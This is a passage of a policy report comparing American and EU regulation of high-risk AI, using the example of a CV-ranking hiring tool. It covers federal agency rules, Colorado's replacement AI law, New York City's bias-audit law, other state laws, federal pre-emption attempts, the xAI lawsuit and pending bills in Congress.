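| Ranking job applicants | Presumed high-impact for federal jobs | High-risk for any employer |
| Deciding who gets public benefits | Presumed high-impact for federal benefits | High-risk |
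| Scoring a person for a loan | Presumed high-impact for federal loans | High-risk for any lender |
| Deciding university admissions | Not on the list, but could meet the definition | High-risk |
| Diagnosing patients | Presumed high-impact in federal health care | Not listed, but EU device law applies |
| Blocking or hiding protected speech | Presumed high-impact | Not listed |

Annex III is a closed list, while an American agency must also check unlisted uses against the general definition. In the EU the provider classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. Under M-25-21 the agency using the system classifies it by how much a decision depends on its output, so two agencies could classify the same tool differently.

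Federal agencies had to comply with the American rules 20 months before the EU's high-risk rules for hiring tools are due to start. But the president can replace an OMB memo without Congress, agencies face no fines for ignoring it, and a rejected applicant generally can't sue to enforce it.

### How voluntary norms become binding

The government can make a recommendation binding by putting it in a contract. Federal contracts for high-impact AI must comply with M-25-21's minimum practices, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. If the vendor sells its tool to an agency but won't share the code, the agency must test the tool another way, for example by having the vendor run it on applications the agency supplies. Private customers can also use contracts to make recommendations binding. The Colorado employer's contract could require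 the vendor to follow NIST's framework, and the employer could sue if the vendor didn't.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, made a new AI clause mandatory for new contracts from 19 October 2026. Contractors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias or weakens a model's safeguards, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government can suspend use of a large language model at any time.

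Contracts can also impose norms that Congress has never debated. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". After objections, GSA removed most references to these principles from its AI contract clause but kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Companies that want federal business have to accept uncertainty about what this phrase covers. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026) that it could mean very different things to different people.

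A public promise can also become enforceable without a contract. The FTC can act against a company that claims to follow a voluntary framework but doesn't, because the claim deceives customers. It brought such cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary programme for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States. This works best when the claim is specific. The FTC could more easily disprove a vendor's claim that it tests every release for bias than a claim that it "empowers" its safety team, which was one of the 2023 commitments.

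Some states give companies a legal defence for following a voluntary framework. Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI guidance or another recognised framework. The law refers to the latest version of NIST's guidance, so a federal revision could change what the defence requires without a vote by the Texas legislature. Colorado's 2024 act would also have given a defence to companies that followed NIST's framework, but it never took effect.

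### Speed against reach

Supporters of voluntary rules argue that such rules can keep up with the technology better than statutes can. NIST's record partly supports this. NIST published its generative AI guidance in July 2024, the same month that the EU published the AI Act, which includes rules for general-purpose models. Companies could use NIST's guidance at once, while the EU's rules for those models did not apply until August 2025. But NIST has now spent 16 months on a revision that consists partly of deletions, twice as long as the EU took to amend a statute.

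The stronger argument is that voluntary guidance can be useful before it is precise. In 2023, NIST could tell companies to measure bias without saying how much was too much. The EU's bias standard has to be more exact because it will carry legal weight, which is one reason it is still unfinished. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and use a single method in several countries. NIST helps companies use one method across countries by publishing comparisons between its framework and other standards.

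The main objection to voluntary rules is that they bind only companies willing to follow them, and the record of the 2023 commitments partly supports this. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74 per cent on tests by Wang and colleagues, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten signatories. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models, but none met the test on helping citizens understand the technology. The scores don't show how much the companies would have done without the commitments, and Wang and colleagues caution that there is still little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better.

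Binding rules don't guarantee compliance either, and DHS was late with its inventory. But the SBA's inspector general could hold the agency to a definition in M-25-21, and the agency agreed to change its process. Nobody has that role when a private vendor ignores NIST's framework. The vendor saves money by not testing its system, and the applicants it ranks are unlikely to find out that it skipped the tests.

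## US state laws on automated decisions

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required private employers with 50 or more staff to check each high-risk tool, such as hiring software, for bias at least once a year, but the legislature replaced the Act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people about the software and let them contest the result. Most other states with laws on automated decisions also rely on notice requirements or discrimination law. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023, but researchers found that few employers had published one.

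### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the law as modelled on the EU's risk-based approach but with a narrower idea of risk. It addressed "algorithmic discrimination", the unlawful treatment of protected groups by software, whereas the EU's AI Act addresses health, safety and fundamental rights in general.

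Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination. The reasonable care standard comes from American negligence law, where a court asks what a careful company would have done. A company that followed the steps in the Act would have started with a presumption that it had taken reasonable care.

For the employer using a CV-ranking tool, those steps included a risk management programme and an impact assessment. The assessment would have described the tool's purpose, data and performance, any risk of discrimination, and what the employer had done about that risk. The employer would have had to repeat the assessment every year and after any substantial change to the tool. Smaller employers were largely exempt if they didn't train the system on their own data.

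The vendor had to supply the information for these assessments and publish a statement about its high-risk systems. If it learned that its tool had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general. A rejected applicant would have received the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a person.

### What the 2026 law kept and dropped

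Senate Bill 26-189 keeps versions of the applicant's rights and removes most of what companies had to do before anyone complained.

| Subject | EU AI Act | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the law | A listed use, judged by intended purpose | AI that is a substantial factor in a listed decision | Software that is more than a trivial factor in a listed decision |
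| Split between maker and user | Provider and deployer | Developer and deployer | Developer and deployer |
| Preventing harm | Provider manages risks, checks data and tests | Both take reasonable care against discrimination | No general duty |
| Check before sale | Conformity assessment | None | None |
| Deployer's impact assessment | Public bodies, lenders and some others | Larger deployers, every year | None |
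| Reports to authorities | Serious incidents | Discrimination the company discovers | None |
| Notice to the person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of a decision | On request, in some cases | After an adverse decision | Within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| Human review | Only under data protection law, for some decisions | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |

Some smaller provisions of Colorado's new law also resemble the EU's. A Colorado company that deliberately turns an ordinary program into a decision-making tool can become its developer, much as an EU company can become a provider. Both laws exclude narrow procedural tasks. Colorado also excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. The European Commission's draft guidelines would similarly require a maker's sales material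 to be consistent with the uses it rules out.

The new law covers more companies than the old one but requires less of each. Goodwin notes that legislators removed exemptions for banks and credit unions and lowered how much the software must affect a decision for the law to apply. The software no longer has to be AI. Some exemptions remain. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms count as compliant, and the law barely applies to most health-care organisations except in hiring.

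The largest loss for applicants is that companies no longer have a duty to look for problems. Colorado requires developers to disclose a tool's "known limitations", so a vendor that has never compared men's scores with women's has no known gap to disclose. The 2024 Act covered risks that a company should have foreseen, whether or not it had looked for them.

The 2026 law relies more on the threat of lawsuits under existing discrimination law. If an applicant wins, the court divides the fault between vendor and employer, and neither can use a contract to pass on the cost of its own discrimination. The vendor is responsible only when the employer used the tool as the vendor intended or advertised. Goodwin suggests this could motivate both companies to do the testing that legislators removed as a requirement. That seems likely for a large vendor that has followed the Workday case, but a small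 vendor may reasonably expect that no rejected applicant will gather enough evidence to sue it.

### Who wanted the change

When Polis signed the 2024 Act, he said that it created a "complex compliance regime" and should be amended, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. He soon formed a working group to revise it. Technology companies and other businesses pushed hard for changes. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the Act's effective date from February to June 2026, and by March 2026 the working group had drafted a replacement. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the original Act.

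*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, a July 2026 commentary from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, credits President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws with narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The dates don't support this well, because Texas enacted its law six months before the order, and Governor Polis had asked for changes to Colorado's law a year and a half before it. The push to weaken Colorado's law began within the state, though federal pressure may have made legislators more willing to compromise in 2026.

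Colorado legislators introduced the final bill, SB26-189, on 1 May 2026 and passed it on 12 May. The Senate voted 34–1 for it and the House 57–6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Supporters at the only Senate hearing with public testimony included the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association (Colorado General Assembly, *Bill Summary for SB26-189*, 2026). Consumer Reports, labour groups and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments, and the hearing record lists no opponents.

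Civil rights groups may have supported the new law without preferring its weaker duties. The 2024 Act had already been delayed once and faced a lawsuit, so a narrower law with wide support may have seemed more likely to provide any protection. Robert Rodriguez, the senator who sponsored both laws, said that in 2024 he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

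### The CV-ranking tool under the new law

The Colorado employer first has to decide whether the law covers its use of the tool. Its recruiters can overrule the ranking, so it might argue that the ranking doesn't materially influence who gets the job. The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that make this argument difficult. The rules presume that a tool's score or ranking of an applicant influenced the decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding, according to a recruiter's newsletter, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026).

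The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that a person actually made the decision. It would have to show that this person had the time, expertise and authority to review substantial information besides the score. Evidence that the employer has made decisions contrary to the tool's output also helps. In the rules' example, an employer can probably rebut the presumption if its hiring manager studies work samples and interviews every candidate, even though the manager has seen the scores, but not if the manager simply hires the top-ranked candidate.

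This test is easier on employers than it might have been. In August the attorney general asked for comments on two possible tests, and Byte Back (2026), a law-firm blog, judged the second easier for companies to satisfy. The adopted list of evidence resembles the second more closely. Still, an employer with 1,000 applications will struggle to rebut the presumption for the applicants the tool ranked lowest, because it bought the tool so that its staff would not have to read those applicants' CVs.

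If the law applies, the vendor must tell the employer about material updates to the tool. The employer must notify applicants, and a prominent notice linked from the application page is enough. Both companies must keep records for at least three years.

If the tool shortlists 260 of the 1,000 applicants and the employer rejects the other 740, each rejected applicant must receive an explanation within 30 days. Under the attorney general's August draft rules, the explanation would have had to give specific reasons, and a reference to "internal standards" would not have been enough. The law firm Fisher Phillips warned in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) that under those draft rules employers could not use a tool whose vendor couldn't supply the main reasons for an individual result.

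A rejected applicant can then ask for more information, which the employer must provide within 15 days. If she asks for a human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review. The reviewer may not use AI. If one in twenty of the rejected applicants asked for a review, the employer would have 37 applications to review by hand. The employer can refuse if a review would not be commercially reasonable. Under the August draft, that would have depended on factors such as the seriousness of the harm, the size of the company and the availability of qualified reviewers.

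Human review works best for individual mistakes. If the tool misread a date and concluded that an applicant had been out of work for two years, she could correct the date and have a person read her CV. She could not demand that the company correct the score itself, because the law excludes scores and predictions from correction. The review is also unlikely to reveal that the tool marks women down in general, because the reviewer looks at one CV and the evidence of bias is the difference between hundreds of men's scores and hundreds of women's.

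It is less clear whether an applicant from Kansas has these rights when she applies for a job in Denver. Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* advises employers that the law does not cover applicants who live outside Colorado. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the law as covering them. The text seems to support that reading, because it defines "consumer" to include anyone a company evaluates for access to an opportunity in Colorado.

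Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. A court can impose penalties of up to $20,000 per violation under the state's consumer protection law. For the law's first year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed it would need less than half of one additional full-time position.

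Enforcement will not begin on 1 January 2027 unless a federal court rules in xAI's lawsuit before then. Under an order in that case, the attorney general cannot act on violations that occur before the court's decision or within 14 days after it. An employer that ignores the law in early January may therefore never face a penalty for it, even if the state eventually wins.

The attorney general has also said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that this promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve months to comply. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger rules.

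### Other states' laws

The table compares Colorado's law with the main rules elsewhere that are in force or due to apply in January 2027.

| Law | What it covers | Main duties | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Software that materially influences decisions in seven areas | Notice, explanation, correction, human review, records | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy rules | Software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in five areas | Notice, access to information, opt-out or appeal, risk assessment | Privacy agency and attorney general | 1 January 2027 for the duties on automated decisions |
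| California employment rules | Software that makes or assists employment decisions | No unlawful discrimination; four years of records | Civil Rights Department and private lawsuits | 1 October 2025 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | AI in hiring, promotion, dismissal and similar decisions | No discriminatory effect; notice | Department of Human Rights and private lawsuits | 1 January 2026 |
| Texas HB 149 | AI systems in general | No intentional unlawful discrimination | Attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
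| New York City Local Law 144 | Tools that largely determine hiring or promotion | Yearly independent bias audit, published summary, notice | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | Enforced since 5 July 2023 |

California's privacy rules give people more control than Colorado's law does, but they apply to fewer systems. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California's rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and only software used without real human involvement. To count as involved, a person must understand the output, consider it with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. If recruiters at a California company use the CV-ranking tool in this way, the rules on automated decisions don't apply. In Colorado, the law is presumed to apply if recruiters merely see the ranking.

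Where the California rules apply, people can learn how the software processed their data even if the decision was in their favor. Businesses must usually let them opt out or appeal the decision to a person. An employer need not offer an opt-out if it uses the software solely to assess whether applicants can do the job and the software does so without unlawful discrimination. An employer relying on that exception would want test results to support its claim.

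California also requires businesses that use such software for significant decisions to complete a risk assessment. For uses that began before 2026, the deadline is the end of 2027. The assessment is the closest surviving state equivalent to the impact assessments that Colorado abandoned, although it comes from privacy law and focuses on risks to personal data.

The state's separate employment rules apply even when a person makes the final decision. They don't require an employer to test its tool for bias, but a court can consider whether it did. An employer that tested carefully and fixed any bias it found would have a better defence than one that never tested.

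Illinois and Texas treat unintended bias differently. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and specifically from using postcodes as a substitute for protected characteristics. Texas prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and under its statute disparate impact alone does not prove intent. If the CV-ranking tool gave women lower scores, the employer could be liable in Illinois but would not break Texas's AI law unless it meant to disadvantage women. The first draft of the Texas bill included duties much like Colorado's for high-risk systems, but legislators dropped them for private companies.

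Connecticut passed its law in the same month that Colorado's replacement became law. The two impose similar duties, and employers must tell workers about AI tools that guide hiring, promotion and firing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026). Connecticut's first requirements began on 1 October 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Under one of them, employers must disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs when they file the advance notices required by federal law. These disclosures may show the public how often companies blame AI for job cuts, but they won't help rejected applicants.

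Virginia nearly became the second state with a broad law on high-risk AI. In early 2025, its legislature passed a bill that would have required reasonable care and impact assessments from July 2026. The attorney general would have enforced it. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025, arguing that it would burden small companies and start-ups and that existing laws already protected people against discrimination.

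### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best available test of mandatory audits for hiring software. An employer using a covered tool must have an independent auditor compare how often the tool selects men and women, and people of different races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law sets no passing score, so an employer could publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although the figures might help someone sue under Title VII.

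For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, under 5 per cent in each case.

Some of the 95 per cent probably used no such software, and others could decide that theirs wasn't covered, so these numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a human decision. An employer can therefore conclude that its tool is exempt because recruiters also read the CVs, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell an exempt employer from one ignoring the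 law.

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When it checked 32 companies, it found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line didn't reach the right department.

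The comptroller's sample was small, and the potential violations were unproven. But both teams looked at the same companies, so sampling can't easily explain the gap between one case and 17. The gap suggests that the low number of complaints reflects applicants' knowledge and the city's methods more than employers' behaviour.

An employer with a poor audit result might also prefer risking a fine to publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination lawsuit. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

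Colorado has fixed one of these weaknesses. An employer there can't easily exempt itself by saying that a recruiter was involved, because it has to prove that the recruiter's review was real. Colorado also requires a personal explanation after each rejection, which an applicant is more likely to notice than a page on a company's website. But an applicant who gets no explanation may not know that she was owed one. The attorney general would then have to find the violation without a complaint, with very little extra staff.

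New York's experience is also a warning for Illinois and Connecticut, whose laws rely heavily on notice. Inspecting employers without waiting for complaints would probably help more than requiring longer notices, and so would a public register of hiring tools, like the database planned under the EU's AI Act. Researchers could use the register to see which employers were required to publish information.

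Few employers appear to have done bias audits, so the city's poor results provide little evidence about whether audits reduce discrimination. Audits remain one of the few ways to find patterns of discrimination that no single applicant can see.

### An American model of notice and appeal

The states are mostly moving away from the EU model, although they borrowed some of its structure. Colorado repealed the American law that most resembled the AI Act, Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas legislators removed comparable duties from theirs. Bloomberg Law sees a general shift from bias audits towards disclosure.

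The clearest model for Colorado's new law is an American statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, to which Goodwin compares it. Under that act, a lender or employer that rejects someone because of a credit report must tell them, and the person can dispute errors in the report. The act relies on people knowing that a report counted against them and having a reason to check it.

This approach works better for credit reports than for CV rankings. A borrower can recognise a debt that isn't hers, but a woman applying for a job can't tell from her own CV whether a man with the same CV would have scored higher.

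California is a partial exception, since its privacy rules require risk assessments and give some people a right to opt out. These requirements resemble EU data protection law more than the AI Act. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that most states still regulate particular sectors or uses of AI, and says it is unclear whether others will follow Colorado.

US and EU rules are more alike on what happens after a decision. A vendor could probably build one system that gives reasons for rejections in both Colorado and the EU. But it could not use its Colorado documents to meet the AI Act's requirements on training data, testing and risk management, because Colorado no longer requires that work.

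## Federal pre-emption of state AI laws and the next Congress

The Trump administration has tried since 2025 to stop states from writing their own AI laws. By early December 2026 Congress had not overridden any of them, so Illinois's ban on discriminatory effects and New York City's audit requirement remained in force, and Colorado's new law was still due to take effect in January. The main bipartisan bill in the House would leave all three in place, because it deals with companies that train the most powerful models.

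### Ways to displace a state law

The Constitution's supremacy clause lets Congress displace state law by statute. A statute can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Title VII is a floor, so Illinois can protect job applicants more strongly than federal law does. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, offers the Clean Air Act as a model of a federal floor. For new cars, the same Act is closer to a ceiling, because only California may seek permission to set its own exhaust standards.

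A federal agency can also displace state law by making a rule, but only within the powers Congress has given it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has clear authority over telephone networks, but Congress has never told it to regulate software that ranks CVs.

Companies and the federal government can challenge a state law in court as unconstitutional. If they win, the state can no longer enforce the law, and no federal rule replaces it.

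Finally, Congress can attach conditions to federal money. In the 1980s it withheld some highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and the Supreme Court upheld the condition. A state can refuse the money and keep its law. Federal officials generally can't add conditions that Congress did not authorise.

An executive order instructs the president's own officials, so it can start a lawsuit or rulemaking but cannot cancel a state law. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that state AI laws stay in effect until a court challenge succeeds or Congress pre-empts them.

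### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The moratorium would have blocked Colorado's 2024 Act and New York City's audit law without creating federal duties to replace them. Ordinary discrimination law would still have applied to hiring software.

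Supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws put it in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority. The procedure is meant for taxes and spending, so senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition of receiving broadband funding. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

An ordinary bill needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end a filibuster, a delaying tactic that lets a minority block a vote. The Center for American Progress expected any new attempt at pre-emption to need 60 votes, and the free-market Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) also concluded that pre-emption would require a compromise between the parties. Supporters tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill in late 2025 and failed again.

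Republicans are also divided over pre-emption. Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, called it the party's biggest internal split on technology, because Republican states have passed technology laws of their own. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed the second attempt at pre-emption, according to the podcast *Trump Calls for Federal AI Standard*.

### The December 2025 order

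On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. He told the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge those laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026 and refer them to the task force, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). States with laws on that list could lose some of the money left over from a federal broadband programme.

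Trump also asked the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI. He asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state rules that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The argument is that if a state forces a model to give a false answer, it forces the developer to deceive customers.

This argument is hard to apply to the CV-ranking tool. A score of 34 out of 100 is a prediction about how well someone will do a job. If the tool marks women down because past managers preferred men, correcting it could make the prediction more accurate.

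The order named only one state law, Colorado's 2024 Act. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July 2026 still cited that Act's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after Colorado had repealed it.

### The March 2026 framework

The December order also told White House advisers to recommend a law to Congress, but not to propose overriding state laws on certain subjects, including child safety and a state's own purchase and use of AI.

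In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state laws that regulate how companies develop AI, or that unduly burden people who use AI for something they could lawfully do without it. States would keep general laws, such as those against fraud. The framework included protections for children but no testing or assessment duties for hiring tools. The White House also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator.

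The framework's part about lawful uses could affect Colorado's new law. An employer there can reject an applicant without giving reasons if a manager reads the CV unaided, but will have to explain the rejection if software materially influenced it. A company could argue that this extra duty unduly burdens the use of AI. The framework has no legal force, so the argument would matter only if Congress adopted similar wording.

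### xAI v. Weiser

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026 to block the 2024 Act before it took effect on 30 June. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out four constitutional claims:

- The Act violated free speech by making xAI change Grok's answers to fit Colorado's view of fairness, and by compelling disclosures.
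- It interfered with commerce between states, because it covered any system that affected even one Colorado resident.
- Terms such as "reasonable care" and "high-risk" were too vague.
- An exemption for software used to increase diversity denied people equal protection of the law.

The free-speech claim is stronger for a chatbot than for a hiring tool. Grok produces text for people to read, whereas a CV ranker helps an employer decide whom to interview, and governments have regulated hiring decisions for decades. The commerce claim became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms affected were in other states.

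The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. It was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under the December order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado was violating equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

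The department argued that a duty to prevent unequal results pushes companies to take race or sex into account. Its Office of Legal Counsel made the same argument about Title VII in June. When a shortlist has limited space, a company that adds a woman because of her sex would have to leave out a man.

But Colorado's Act required reasonable care against "unlawful" differences, not equal shortlisting rates, and a vendor could often have met that requirement by removing a variable unrelated to the job. The diversity exemption was also narrower than the department suggests. It applied only to Colorado's own definition of discrimination, so Title VII would still have prohibited an employer from rejecting men because of their sex.

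If courts accepted the department's first argument against Colorado's law, Illinois's ban on AI with discriminatory effects would be an obvious next target. Title VII's own disparate-impact rule would be vulnerable to much the same reasoning.

### Where the Colorado case stands

No judge has ruled on the merits of any of these claims. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused the case and shielded companies from penalties while it was pending, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported. Weiser had already said, in a joint motion described by StateScoop, that he did not intend to enforce the 2024 Act, or any replacement, until he had finished writing the rules for it.

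The order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gives xAI 28 days after the final adoption of those rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. xAI may also amend its complaint by that deadline. Weiser adopted rules on 19 November, so the deadline should fall around 17 December.

xAI will have a much harder target than it had in April. The new law has no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was at the centre of the free-speech claim and the Justice Department's first argument. The diversity exemption belonged to a definition in the repealed Act. xAI could still attack the duties to give notice and explanations as compelled speech, but courts usually treat requirements to disclose plain facts about a product more leniently than orders to change its content.

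xAI may also struggle to show that the new law harms it, because it could probably keep Grok within the law's exclusion for general chatbots by changing its usage policy.

xAI has so far failed to block AI laws in two other states. In March 2026 a judge refused to block California's law on disclosing training data because xAI had not shown that the law would expose trade secrets, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025). In September another judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed that decision, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Neither decision settles how far the Constitution limits state rules on hiring software.

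Colorado will also have a new attorney general in January 2027. Jena Griswold, the secretary of state, won the November election, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*. She will take over the defence of the law from Weiser, whose promise to concentrate on the worst violations does not bind her.

### The House draft of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would pre-empt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists the state laws affected, including frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, as well as California's training-data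 law and part of its watermarking law.

In return, frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. They would also have to undergo a form of outside audit and could not retaliate against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Fines could reach $1 million a day. Most companies that merely use AI would have no new duties, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

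The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. This criticism is fair for model development but not for hiring, where states could still have passed stricter rules.

But the line between development and use is not always clear. Colorado's new law requires the vendor of a CV-ranking tool to tell employers what categories of data went into it. Trahan's office said the draft would displace California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, and a vendor could argue that it would displace Colorado's similar rule too. Colorado could reply that its rule exists to help employers use the tool properly. That seems the better reading, but the vendor's argument would be strong enough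 to take to court.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced part of the draft as a bill, the FRONTIER Act. Three sponsors are Republicans and three are Democrats. The bill would apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties would increase in tiers with a developer's revenue and AI spending. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the thresholds for the middle tier as $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

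The bill would override state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports only where they concern catastrophic risk from frontier models. It would expressly preserve general laws and state rules for those who deploy and use AI. Colorado's law would therefore be less likely to be pre-empted than under the June draft.

Catastrophic risk here means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack. A hiring tool could unfairly reject 100,000 women without posing a catastrophic risk under this definition. Even if a large frontier developer sold the tool, the independent auditors required by the bill would check how the company managed catastrophic risk, not whether the tool was fair to women.

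### Bills that would cover hiring

Some Democrats have proposed federal duties for high-risk uses. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Senator Ron Wyden reintroduced in June 2025, would make larger companies assess the effects of software that helps decide who gets jobs, loans and housing, and report summaries to the FTC. The AI Civil Rights Act would require independently audited evaluations and ban discriminatory effects.

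| Proposal | State laws it would displace | New federal duties for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | None |
| March 2026 framework | Laws on AI development and undue burdens on lawful uses | None |
| June 2026 draft | Laws on model development, for three years | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Duties on catastrophic risk from frontier models | None |
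| Algorithmic Accountability Act | None | Impact assessments and reports to the FTC |
| AI Civil Rights Act | None | Audited evaluations and a ban on discriminatory effects |

Only the last two proposals would bring American hiring law closer to the EU's AI Act. Wyden's bill would require the vendor or employer to look for problems before anyone complained, which Colorado no longer requires, but it would not create a CE mark. Democrats first introduced a version in 2019, and neither chamber has passed it, even when Democrats controlled both in 2021 and 2022.

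All of these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Associated Press figures cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). From January they will choose which bills reach a vote, so a moratorium on state AI laws like the one proposed in 2025 has little chance of passing.

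Democrats will not be able to legislate alone. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) estimated the morning after the election that they might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. President Trump also keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, so on Hashim's figures Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

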